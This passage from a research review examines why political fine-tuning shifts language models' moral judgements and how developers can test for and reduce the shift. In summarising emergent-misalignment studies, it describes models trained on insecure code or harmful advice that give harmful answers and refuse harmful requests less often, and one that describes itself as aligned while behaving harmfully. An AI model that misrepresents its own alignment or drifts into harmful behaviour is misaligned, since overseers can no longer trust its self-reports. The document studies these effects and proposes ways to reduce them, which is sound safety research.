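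Two studies that Marks and colleagues summarize looked for characters inside models. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour more strongly than any other, and they could amplify or suppress the behaviour by turning the feature up or down. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had.

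Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, which they call persona vectors. They found each one by comparing the model's activations under opposing system prompts, such as an evil one and a kind one. Adding the vector to the activations produces the trait. Prompts and fine-tuning data both shift a model along the same vectors, which suggests that prompted and trained personas rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Neither study looked at political personas or at the moral foundations.

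### Why the change is broad

The character explanation leaves open why a model would change its whole character when a change of views on tax would satisfy the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to Robert Graham and colleagues, they found that a broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn than a narrow change. This is plausible, since a general change improves the answer to every training example, while a narrow one needs the same change plus a rule about when to apply it. Every example is on the training topic, so the training data contain nothing that would teach such a rule.

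Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely spread follows learning. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then tested them on others. Across models and training settings, the two rates of bad answers fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

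where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. For example, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of questions on the training subject gives them to 31 per cent elsewhere. If the first rate rises to 84 per cent, the second rises to about 62.

When the researchers trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, a straight line relating how much a model learned to how far the training spread accounted for 97 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.97). Common ways of restraining training, such as smaller adapters or a penalty on large weights, changed the slope β by at most 0.13 in the model they examined most closely. These methods reduced the spread mainly by reducing how much the model learned. Some models departed from the pattern. After training on extreme sports, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical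 advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. If political training behaves the same way, teaching a model a view of taxation more thoroughly should also change its other answers more, but no one has fitted this line for political and moral answers.

How broadly training changes a model's behaviour also seems to depend on which character the training changes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a default character influences the model's behaviour even when a prompt asks for a different one. They trained 120 versions of two models on habits such as mentioning goblins or praising the user, each under one of 15 system prompts. The more the model's activations under the training prompt differed from those under the default prompt, the more the habit stayed confined to the training prompt (r = 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B).

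The researchers then reduced the distance by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. After that, they taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. The gap between sycophancy under that prompt and under other prompts was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the first step. On this account, training political answers without a system prompt would change the model's default character, and the effects could show up almost anywhere.

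### Objections to the character explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data explains the spread of harmful behaviour better than a change of character does. For 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's activations. The trained models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

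They also compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil instead. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 in the trained models and −0.08 in the prompted ones. But the prompted average combines +0.69 for Gemma 3 27B with −0.66 for Olmo 3.1 32B, which was as strong as Olmo's correlation after training. A model might also take on a character more fully in conversations that resemble its training, which would produce the same pattern. The result is good evidence against a complete switch to a new character, but it doesn't rule out a partial one.

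The new character may also be incoherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 32B on each of six harmful datasets, then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI. The copies trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description as more like themselves at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice picked the aligned one every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. When asked which of two answers was its own, the insecure-code copy correctly picked its harmless answers 97 per cent of the time and its most harmful ones 14 per cent of the time. A politically trained model could likewise give a conservative's judgement of a disloyal friend and still describe itself as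 neutral.

The easiest way to refute the character explanation is with inoculation prompting, where every training prompt would ask for a right-wing answer. Giving one would then show only that the assistant follows instructions, so if the explanation is right, the moral shift should mostly disappear. If the shift stayed the same size, the model's inferred character would be very unlikely to be the cause.

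### Political and moral concepts that overlap

Political training might change a model's moral judgement without giving it a new character if its concepts of politics and morality already overlap. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied how political personas affect this overlap. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat, as a conservative Republican or as a helpful assistant, or gave it no instruction. Under each condition, they put each of nearly 10,000 common English words into five short prompts, such as a request to define the word. They then averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt to get one vector per word for each condition.

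They then built 33 semantic axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. For each axis, they took ten pairs of opposite words and averaged the differences between their vectors. The cosine of the angle between two axes shows how closely the model relates them. A cosine of 1 means the axes point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (r = .02). Words nearer "good" tended to be nearer "liberal" under the liberal persona (r = .75) and nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = .79).

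This reversal is not very surprising, because telling a model to speak as a Republican more or less tells it to approve of conservative things. More interestingly, the personas also differed on hardness and collectives, which no prompt had mentioned. "Hard" aligned with "good" at a cosine of .29 under the conservative persona but was unrelated to it under the liberal one. "Collective" aligned with "good" at .29 under the liberal persona and hardly at all under the conservative one.

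The researchers repeated the analysis on seven more models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families. The differences between the liberal and conservative personas were very similar from model to model, with an average correlation of .84. These differences also resembled those between simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (.64 on average).

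Next came a steering test. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along one axis while it rated words on another, for example towards "hard" while it chose between "good" and "bad". If x is the activation vector and â is the axis scaled to length 1, the pushed vector is

x′ = x ± 0.33 × ‖x‖ × â,

so every push was a third as long as the original vector. They tried all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes, with 1,000 words each. If the geometry matters for behaviour, a push should have a larger side effect on a rating whose axis is closely aligned with it. The table shows how well the alignments under each persona predicted the side effects (as correlations).

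| Alignments used for the prediction | Side effects under the liberal persona | Side effects under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona's | .59 | .74 |
| The helpful assistant's | .54 | .64 |
| The opposite persona's | .44 | .57 |

Each persona's own alignments were the best predictor. Based on the squared correlations, they accounted for 35 and 55 per cent of the variation, while the opposite persona's accounted for 19 and 32 per cent. So a political persona changes the connections between concepts but leaves much of the structure in place.

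The researchers also trained classifiers to predict moral acceptability from the activations. They did this without a persona, using uncontroversial pairs of actions, such as truthfully telling a supervisor about an illness and lying about one to avoid work. The classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate and remained highly accurate under both personas. But their predictions on disputed subjects, such as abortion and gun ownership, changed a great deal. For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one, depending on the classifier.

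This suggests that a political persona mostly changes moral judgement where morality and politics meet. But a classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable would miss a change in how serious a wrong seems, which the moral foundations vignettes measure. The axes also don't match the five foundations.

All of this comes from prompts, and none of it from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning works in a similar way, the expected spillover is easy to calculate. A push of size d along a political direction moves the model along a moral direction by

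d × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3, a push of 2 to the right moves the moral reading by 0.6, and the same push to the left moves it by −0.6. The good–bad axis was almost unrelated to the political one when Llama had no persona, however, so fine-tuning might have to bring out a political character before that particular link existed. Yu and colleagues did find that steering along the moral foundations changed answers about ideology, so some other links may be there from the start.

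A researcher could test whether overlapping concepts explain the shift by measuring how much each moral foundation's direction overlaps with the political direction before training. If the explanation is right, the foundations with the most overlap should move furthest. If loyalty had no overlap and still moved as much as the others, overlapping concepts could not be the reason.

### Neurons shared between political topics

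Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of spread in individual neurons, the small units in a model's feed-forward layers. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model on each of six political topics. They then ran both versions on the same prompts and answers and compared every neuron's activation at each token of the answer:

score = √(average squared difference between the right-leaning and left-leaning versions).

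A high score means that a neuron behaves differently depending on the direction of the training. For each of six topics, the researchers listed the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They classed neurons on all six lists as general political neurons and the rest of each list as topic-specific, even if a neuron was on several lists. General neurons made up about 4.35 per cent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 per cent.

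To test whether the neurons affect the answers, the researchers copied neuron activations from the version tuned toward the political right into the original model as it generated text. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the matching topic.

Freezing the general neurons during training also reduced the spread to untrained topics, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical change on the five untrained topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's figure of about 20 per cent seems to be this drop of 0.21 points, which is a third of the original change. The other two-thirds must have come from something other than changes to the general neurons.

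It is also unclear how political these neurons are. Almost 90% of those selected were common to all six topics, and most were in the layers nearest the output, where neurons might respond to tone or vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these neurons with ones selected from two models trained to differ in something non-political, such as politeness, and they didn't ask any moral questions outside politics.

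This explanation could account for the shift in moral judgement only if the same neurons influence moral judgement too. If they do, copying them into a model without the political training should change its ratings of the vignettes, and freezing them during political training should reduce the moral shift. If freezing them stopped a model from moving right on immigration but its judgements of disloyal friends shifted as much as before, something else must be causing that shift.

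### Looser answers after any fine-tuning

The remaining explanation could apply to fine-tuning on any subject. Developers train chat models to avoid giving opinions and to answer consistently. A small fine-tune changes the weights to fit new examples, and those examples don't reinforce the earlier behaviour. The model may then start to give opinions, or its answers may become less consistent.

Costa and Vicente's persona experiments are good evidence for the second effect, because even training on secure code made answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire less consistent. Training on correct medical advice cut consistency by 26 per cent in two Qwen models, and training on harmful advice cut it by 38 to 47 per cent.

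The evidence that training makes models more opinionated is harder to interpret. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained three models to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. They then had each model choose which of two traits to show in a conversation, from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. Preferences became much stronger after training, as we would expect from loosening. But the three models' rankings also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. Learning the same character would explain this convergence, whereas loosening would not.

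Seemingly trivial features of the data can also produce what looks like a change in values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of the recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. If the left-wing answers in a political dataset were longer than the right-wing ones, the models trained on each set could differ because of length, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of ideology.

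If political training works by loosening the effects of a model's earlier training, then left-wing, right-wing and balanced training should have similar effects, because all three disturb the same earlier training. Loosening alone cannot explain why two models' moral judgements would move in opposite directions.

### Comparing the predictions

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for moral answers.

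| Explanation | Left-wing and right-wing training | Balanced training | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character | Opposite shifts, resembling the people who would write the answers | Little change, unless the answers suggest a different speaker | The shift stays the same when prompts ask for the slant |
| Overlapping concepts | Opposite shifts, largest where overlap with politics is greatest | Little change | Foundations with no overlap move just as far |
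| Shared neurons | Opposite shifts, if the neurons also affect moral answers | Little change | The shift survives when the neurons are frozen |
| Loosening | Similar shifts | A similar shift | The two sides move apart and the balanced model stays put |

GPT-4.1's answers to moral questions moved left after left-leaning economics training, moved right after right-leaning training, and barely moved after balanced training. Loosening cannot explain this pattern. Robert Graham and colleagues found shifts in the same directions in a smaller check that used an existing opinion survey and no model judge. The partisan score was +0.05 before the political training, +0.01 after right-leaning training, and +0.07 after left-leaning training.

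Training a model on a classical-music snob's opinions shifted its answers in mixed directions. This suggests that the model took on a new character, since turning up a set of general political neurons should have moved all the answers in one direction. Robert Graham and colleagues also noticed that their right-leaning economics model resembled a recognizable kind of person, in that it took up claims about race and intelligence when a question framed them academically but resisted conspiracy theories.

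The slight preference for turning right after training on right-leaning economics fits an explanation based on overlapping concepts better than one based on character, because a link between two senses of the word "right" is enough to produce it. At least some spillover can therefore be explained without character, although a preference for turning right is very different from a moral judgement.

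Loosening best explains Terry's sports result, where the supposedly conservative and liberal models moved in much the same way. It probably also explains part of Gemma 3's result, where free-form answers moved further right after balanced training than after right-leaning training. Loosening may also work together with the other mechanisms. A few examples in a prompt don't bring out a right-leaning character in GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning may weaken the habits that keep it from appearing.

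For GPT-4.1, a new character and overlapping concepts are the strongest candidates, but existing results don't show how much each contributes. To help separate the two, a developer could train a model on free-market answers that clearly come from someone who is liberal on everything except economics. If the model takes on the speaker's character, its moral answers should stay liberal. If overlapping concepts are responsible, those answers should move right, because free-market views usually go with conservative ones.

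## How can a developer test for spillover and reduce it?

A developer can test whether political fine-tuning has changed a model's moral answers without knowing the mechanism. No one has published a full test of this kind for political training, but most of its parts exist. Many come from Kaplan, who turned his work on harmful advice into a short procedure for other developers.

### Training the versions to compare

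A developer can start by training three copies of the model on the same questions, with the same number of examples and the same settings. One copy gets right-leaning answers, one left-leaning and one neutral. The neutral copy helps the developer avoid blaming politics for changes that any fine-tuning would cause, which can be large. When Kaplan trained models on correct medical advice alone, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen without reasoning. Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning copies also helps, because a change that appears in both is probably not due to either slant.

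Neutral training data are hard to write. Even the balanced economics answers that Robert Graham and colleagues used moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. A developer could therefore train a second neutral copy of the model on a subject with no political sides, such as spreadsheet formulas. Either neutral copy can serve as the baseline if the two score alike, but if they differ, the developer should report the political effect relative to both.

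The sets of answers should also match in length and tone, or the copies might differ because one set was longer or more emphatic. Kaplan matched the length and tone of his risky and prudent financial answers, but different models had written them, and he accepts that some differences in style may remain. Having one model write all the sets would remove most of this problem.

The developer should then train each copy several times with different random seeds, to avoid mistaking one unusual run for a real effect. When Kaplan repeated three of his fine-tunes with new seeds, the models' behaviour agreed within the margins of error, although readings of their internal activations differed by up to about a fifth of the full shift. Repeats need not take long. Robert Graham and colleagues trained 16 adapters for Gemma 3 12B in about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor, so training three slants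 with five seeds each would take about as long.

### Asking the questions

Next, the developer removes moral items with political content, so that newly learned political opinions don't count as moral change. Ideally, the developer does this before seeing any results, because sorting the items afterwards would let them choose the conclusion. The vignettes need the same screening, since a few are close to politics.

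A developer should use the vignettes and real requests for advice as well as the MFQ, because a model may change how it fills in questionnaires without changing the advice it gives. Jung and colleagues have published the dilemmas from their advice test, which a developer could reuse.

The developer should first check which choice the researchers counted as favouring each foundation. In one loyalty dilemma, an employee wonders whether to report an underperforming colleague to the manager, and the researchers counted reporting as the loyal choice. Reporting may be loyal to the team, but many people would call it disloyal to the colleague.

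The developer should ask each questionnaire item with the answer options in both orders. This guards against the model picking answers by their position in the list, which was a serious problem in the tests by Jung and colleagues. It also helps to choose questions that the starting model doesn't already answer at the top or bottom of the scale, because those answers can't move any further in that direction.

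Developers need to report a result for each moral foundation, because an overall score can hide changes in individual ones. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven traits fell by 2.6 points after harmful training, which was within the noise, while the score for turning down extra resources and powers fell by about 18 points. Similarly, a rise in loyalty and a fall in care could cancel out in an overall score.

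### Checking the test itself

In a null test, the developer gives the same model the whole test twice and compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. This shows how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. Kaplan did this for 40 model versions and settings. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on accepting shutdown or changes, and none on harmful requests, which is about what chance would produce. If null tests show a difference much more often than one time in 20, the margins of error are too narrow. All versions should run on the same server, because the same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

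A developer can train several versions of the model, each with a different share of right-leaning examples. Every version gets the same total, say 200 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent are right-leaning and the rest give neutral answers. If the loyalty score rises steadily with the right-leaning share, neither chance nor fine-tuning in general is a likely explanation, because every version was trained on the same number of examples. The comparison also shows how much slanted data it takes to produce a noticeable change.

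If the model can reason before it answers, the developer should test it with reasoning both on and off, because in some of Kaplan's models most of the change showed up only with reasoning off. The developer should also track unanswered questions. Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen models ran out of tokens at least once on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. He discarded those attempts and asked again, which probably hid some of the change, because it seemed larger where the reasoning was longest.

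### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer gives four versions of a model the MFQ and gets these loyalty scores.

| Version | Loyalty | Change from starting model | Change from neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.6 | | |
| Neutral training | 2.9 | +0.3 | |
| Right-leaning training | 3.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Left-leaning training | 2.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

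Right-leaning training seems to raise loyalty by 0.8, but the neutral control also raises it by 0.3, so the effect of the slant is 0.5. Left-leaning training seems to leave loyalty almost unchanged because the general effect of fine-tuning offsets most of the slant's effect of −0.4.

The developer then removes the two loyalty items about country, and the average effect of right-leaning training falls from 0.5 to 0.2 points per item. Across all six items, the ratings had risen by 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 points. The four remaining items account for 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, so the two country items account for the other 2.2, or 73 per cent, which means that most of the apparent change in loyalty was political.

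Four items are too few to tell whether the remaining 0.2 is real. Asking them more often or rephrasing them doesn't solve this, because answers to versions of the same question tend to be correlated. Kaplan therefore bases his margins of error on the number of distinct questions.

Suppose the developer switches to 40 non-political loyalty scenes and again finds an average difference of 0.2 between the right-leaning and neutral versions. If the difference varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.6, then

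standard error = 0.6 / √40 ≈ 0.095

95 per cent interval = 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.01 to 0.39.

The interval only just excludes zero. A test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.27, so this test would often miss a true effect of 0.2. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 would take (2.8 × 0.6 / 0.2)² ≈ 71 scenes, and an effect half as large would take four times as many. With only the four MFQ items, an effect would have to be 0.84 to have the same chance of being detected.

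This interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. If three pairs of runs give effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from −0.05 to 0.45. Five pairs with the same average and spread would narrow it to 0.08 to 0.32, which is a good reason to use five seeds rather than three.

The same arithmetic suggests that the advice test may have too few dilemmas. Jung and colleagues have 43 about loyalty. If political training changed the advice in one out of five, the standard deviation of the change across dilemmas would be about 0.45, and a single run could reliably detect only shifts of about 19 percentage points or more. The highest and lowest of their 16 models differed by only 14 points on loyalty, so a developer would probably need to write more dilemmas.

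To show that there is no important spillover, a developer needs more than a non-significant result. Kaplan uses the 90 per cent interval to report how large a change could remain undetected. Suppose the developer has decided that changes within ±0.2 are harmless, and measures a change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06. The interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, which is within ±0.2, so the model passes.

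### Mixing in general data

Robert Graham and colleagues tried to reduce spillover by adding 200 general examples, on programming, productivity and everyday how-to questions, to their 200 economics examples. The table compares the shifts from this mix with the shifts from the original data and from the same economics answers rewritten in a chatbot's usual tone. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

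| Training data | Right-leaning, moral questions | Left-leaning, moral questions | Right-leaning, all ten categories | Left-leaning, all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic answers | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| Academic answers plus general data | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Answers in a chatbot's tone | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +0.16 |

Mixing in other data almost removed the right-leaning model's moral shift, which remained significant in only two of the ten categories (environment, and science and technology). The left-leaning model kept about half of its average shift, and its shift remained significant in all ten categories. The researchers think this is because GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, so right-leaning training works against that tendency and its effect weakens more when other data dilute it.

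Mixing also made the right-leaning model less extreme. On a scale from 0 (extreme) to 1 (safe), the starting model scored 0.86 on prompts that often pushed towards hard-right views, the right-leaning model scored 0.60 and its mixed version scored 0.78. The researchers add that mixing made no difference to extremity on the left, but they tested this with the same prompts, on which the left-leaning model was not extreme even without mixing.

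It is unclear whether the mixed models still gave the intended answers about economics, because the paper's results on new economics questions don't include them. A developer should measure both and calculate

spillover ratio = shift on moral questions / shift on the trained topic.

Without mixing, the ratio was 0.15 / 0.23 = 0.65 for the right-leaning model and 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62 for the left-leaning one. If mixing reduces both shifts in proportion, the ratio stays the same, and the developer could have achieved as much by training less. This is plausible because Mukherjee and colleagues found that common restraints on training mostly work by reducing how much the model learns. Mixing also has limits, since Chen and colleagues still found spread between political topics when only 2 per cent of the training data was political.

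### Changing the tone

Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual tone reduced the average shift by more than a third for the right-leaning model and by about a sixth for the left-leaning one. It also nearly eliminated the right-leaning model's extreme answers to open questions.

The results are less encouraging on measures that don't use a model judge. On the forced-choice moral questions that Robert Graham and colleagues used, the chatbot tone raised the right-leaning model's share of left-coded answers only from 20 to 30 per cent, still far below the balanced model's share. On the opinion survey, it didn't bring either political model closer to the starting model. The tone may therefore have changed how political the answers sounded more than it changed the models' leanings.

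A chatbot tone did not always make models less extreme, either. With it, the right-leaning economics model was as extreme as without it on the prompts that pushed towards hard-right views. The model trained on a classical-music snob's opinions gave slightly more extreme answers to the open questions with the chatbot tone (12 per cent, compared with 7 without it). A chatbot tone is easy to add, but a developer should not rely on it alone.

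### Prompting as a preview or a substitute

Before training, a developer can put a few of the training examples in a prompt and check for a moral shift. In tests by Robert Graham and colleagues, this method predicted the effect of left-leaning economics training on moral answers very well, but missed the effect of right-leaning training entirely. On criminal justice, prompting with right-leaning examples shifted answers 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning on them shifted answers 0.31 to the right.

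Kaplan found a similar gap. Fine-tuning Qwen on harmful advice clearly changed its self-interest score. But when he instead put 100 exchanges containing harmful medical advice into the conversation before each question, the score stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct advice. A shift in the preview is therefore a useful warning, but fine-tuning can still change the model when the preview shows no shift.

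For a right-leaning stance on economics, a prompt may be better than fine-tuning, because the right-leaning prompt changed GPT-4.1's answers about economics but not its moral answers. A prompt has no such advantage for a left-leaning stance, because the left-leaning prompt shifted moral answers as much as fine-tuning did. A developer who wanted to avoid spillover would also omit the prompt's instruction to keep the same values on all topics.

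### Freezing political neurons

Zhang and colleagues reduced spillover between topics in all four models they tested by freezing the general political neurons during training. The table shows the typical change on topics outside the training data, averaged over six training topics, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary training | Political neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
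| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The reduction was between a third and two-fifths in every model, but it varied by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread from training on crime fell from 0.85 to 0.43, while the spread from training on science fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. Llama's average spread went back up to 0.58 when the researchers froze more neurons, selecting them from the top 25 per cent on each topic instead of the top 5 per cent.

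This remedy is also harder to use than the others because the developer needs access to the model's weights and has to find the neurons, which took Zhang and colleagues 12 fine-tunes per model. They tested the remedy only with right-leaning training and political questions, so it may not reduce moral spillover.

### When spillover is a fault

A simulated voter should have the moral views that go with the voter's politics. He et al. wanted a model that could anticipate how each side would react to a controversy, so they counted a closer match to that side's moral language as a success. A simulated conservative that lacked a conservative's moral reasoning might respond wrongly to a new proposal, so removing the moral shift would make the model worse at simulating voters.

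Anyone building a simulated voter should check its positions on issues as well as its moral language. On the six topics from Congress, fine-tuning brought the model's moral language closer to real tweets but moved its positions further from real ones. The average divergence in positions rose from 0.33 to 0.37 for liberals and from 0.42 to 0.55 for conservatives.

The case for reducing spillover is stronger for a general assistant with a set policy stance. A company might train its assistant to defend a particular policy on pay and find that it also judges disloyal friends more harshly. Someone who asks the assistant about a friend has no reason to expect this and so can't allow for it. Politics explains very little of the variation in people's moral scores, so a model that infers a whole moral outlook from a view about pay is applying a stereotype. A large change therefore can't be justified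 as imitating real people.

There are reasonable arguments against reducing spillover. Current models tend to put more weight on care and fairness than people do, so the starting model is not morally neutral, and preserving its profile is also a choice. Some consistency between a model's policy views and its morals may also be desirable. An assistant that defends performance pay because people should get what they earn could sensibly apply the same principle when flatmates argue about chores. But this argument covers only the principles that the policy depends on, so in this case it might justify a change in proportionality but not in loyalty or purity.

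The developer should decide before training which moral foundations may change and by how much. For a simulated conservative, the developer can base these limits on the differences between real liberals and conservatives. For a general assistant, the limits should be close to zero, except for principles that the policy stance depends on.

One model may be able to serve both purposes. He and colleagues trained a single model to take whichever side an instruction named, and Zhao and colleagues found that habits learned under a distinctive prompt can appear mostly when that prompt is used. No one has checked whether this works for moral judgements, so the developer would also need to run the moral tests without the instruction, as ordinary users would encounter the model.
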